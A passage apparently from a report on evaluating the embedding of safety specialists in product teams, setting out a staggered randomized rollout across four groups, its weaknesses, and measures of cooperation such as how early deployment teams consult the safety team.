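| Teams | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5) | No specialist | Specialist | After placement | After placement |
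| Group B (5) | No specialist | No specialist | Specialist | After placement |
| Group C (5) | No specialist | No specialist | No specialist | Specialist |
| Group D (5) | No specialist | No specialist | No specialist | No specialist |

The company can compare each team with its own earlier results and with teams still waiting. It can also learn from group A whether the improvement lasts after the specialist leaves. Since the company can't help every team at once, a random order is a fair way to decide who waits.

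The plan has weaknesses. If the company changes its bonus scheme in the third quarter, uptake may rise everywhere, and only a comparison with teams still waiting would show that embedding wasn't responsible. Group D should therefore wait until the following year. Waiting teams may also copy the tests that group A has started using, which would make embedding look less useful than it is. Group C may do better than group A only because the specialists will be better at the job by their third placement. The plan also needs a rule for findings that testers report in one quarter and teams fix in the next, such as a June finding fixed in August. Preferably, these would count toward the quarter in which testers reported them.

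Managers will want to break the random order for a risky launch, and they should be free to, because no dangerous product should go without help for the sake of a trial. The company can exclude such teams from the comparison before it starts. With five teams in each group, the result will still be uncertain, but publishing it would let others combine it with results from other small trials.

### Measuring cooperation

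Embedding is also meant to help safety and deployment teams work together, which fix rates measure only indirectly. The most useful single measure is how many weeks before launch a deployment team first consults the safety team. The median is better than the average, because one project that asks for advice a year ahead can greatly raise the average even when ten others ask the day before launch.

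A team can meet an early-consultation target by sending an email, even if it has no intention of listening. So the register should also record which side initiated the contact and whether it changed the design. Other measures are the share of launches that the safety team learns about from the public announcement and the median time before a finding gets its first reply.

Asking people is worthwhile if the company asks both sides and people at different levels. In the survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners by the Cyentia Institute and Cobalt, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing security findings, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. An executive who relies on the impressions of other top executives will see no need for a register.

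A rise in the number of open findings can be a good sign, because engineers who trust the safety team start to report faults in their own products. The insurer should count these reports separately, because otherwise the team that has become most honest will have the worst record in the company.
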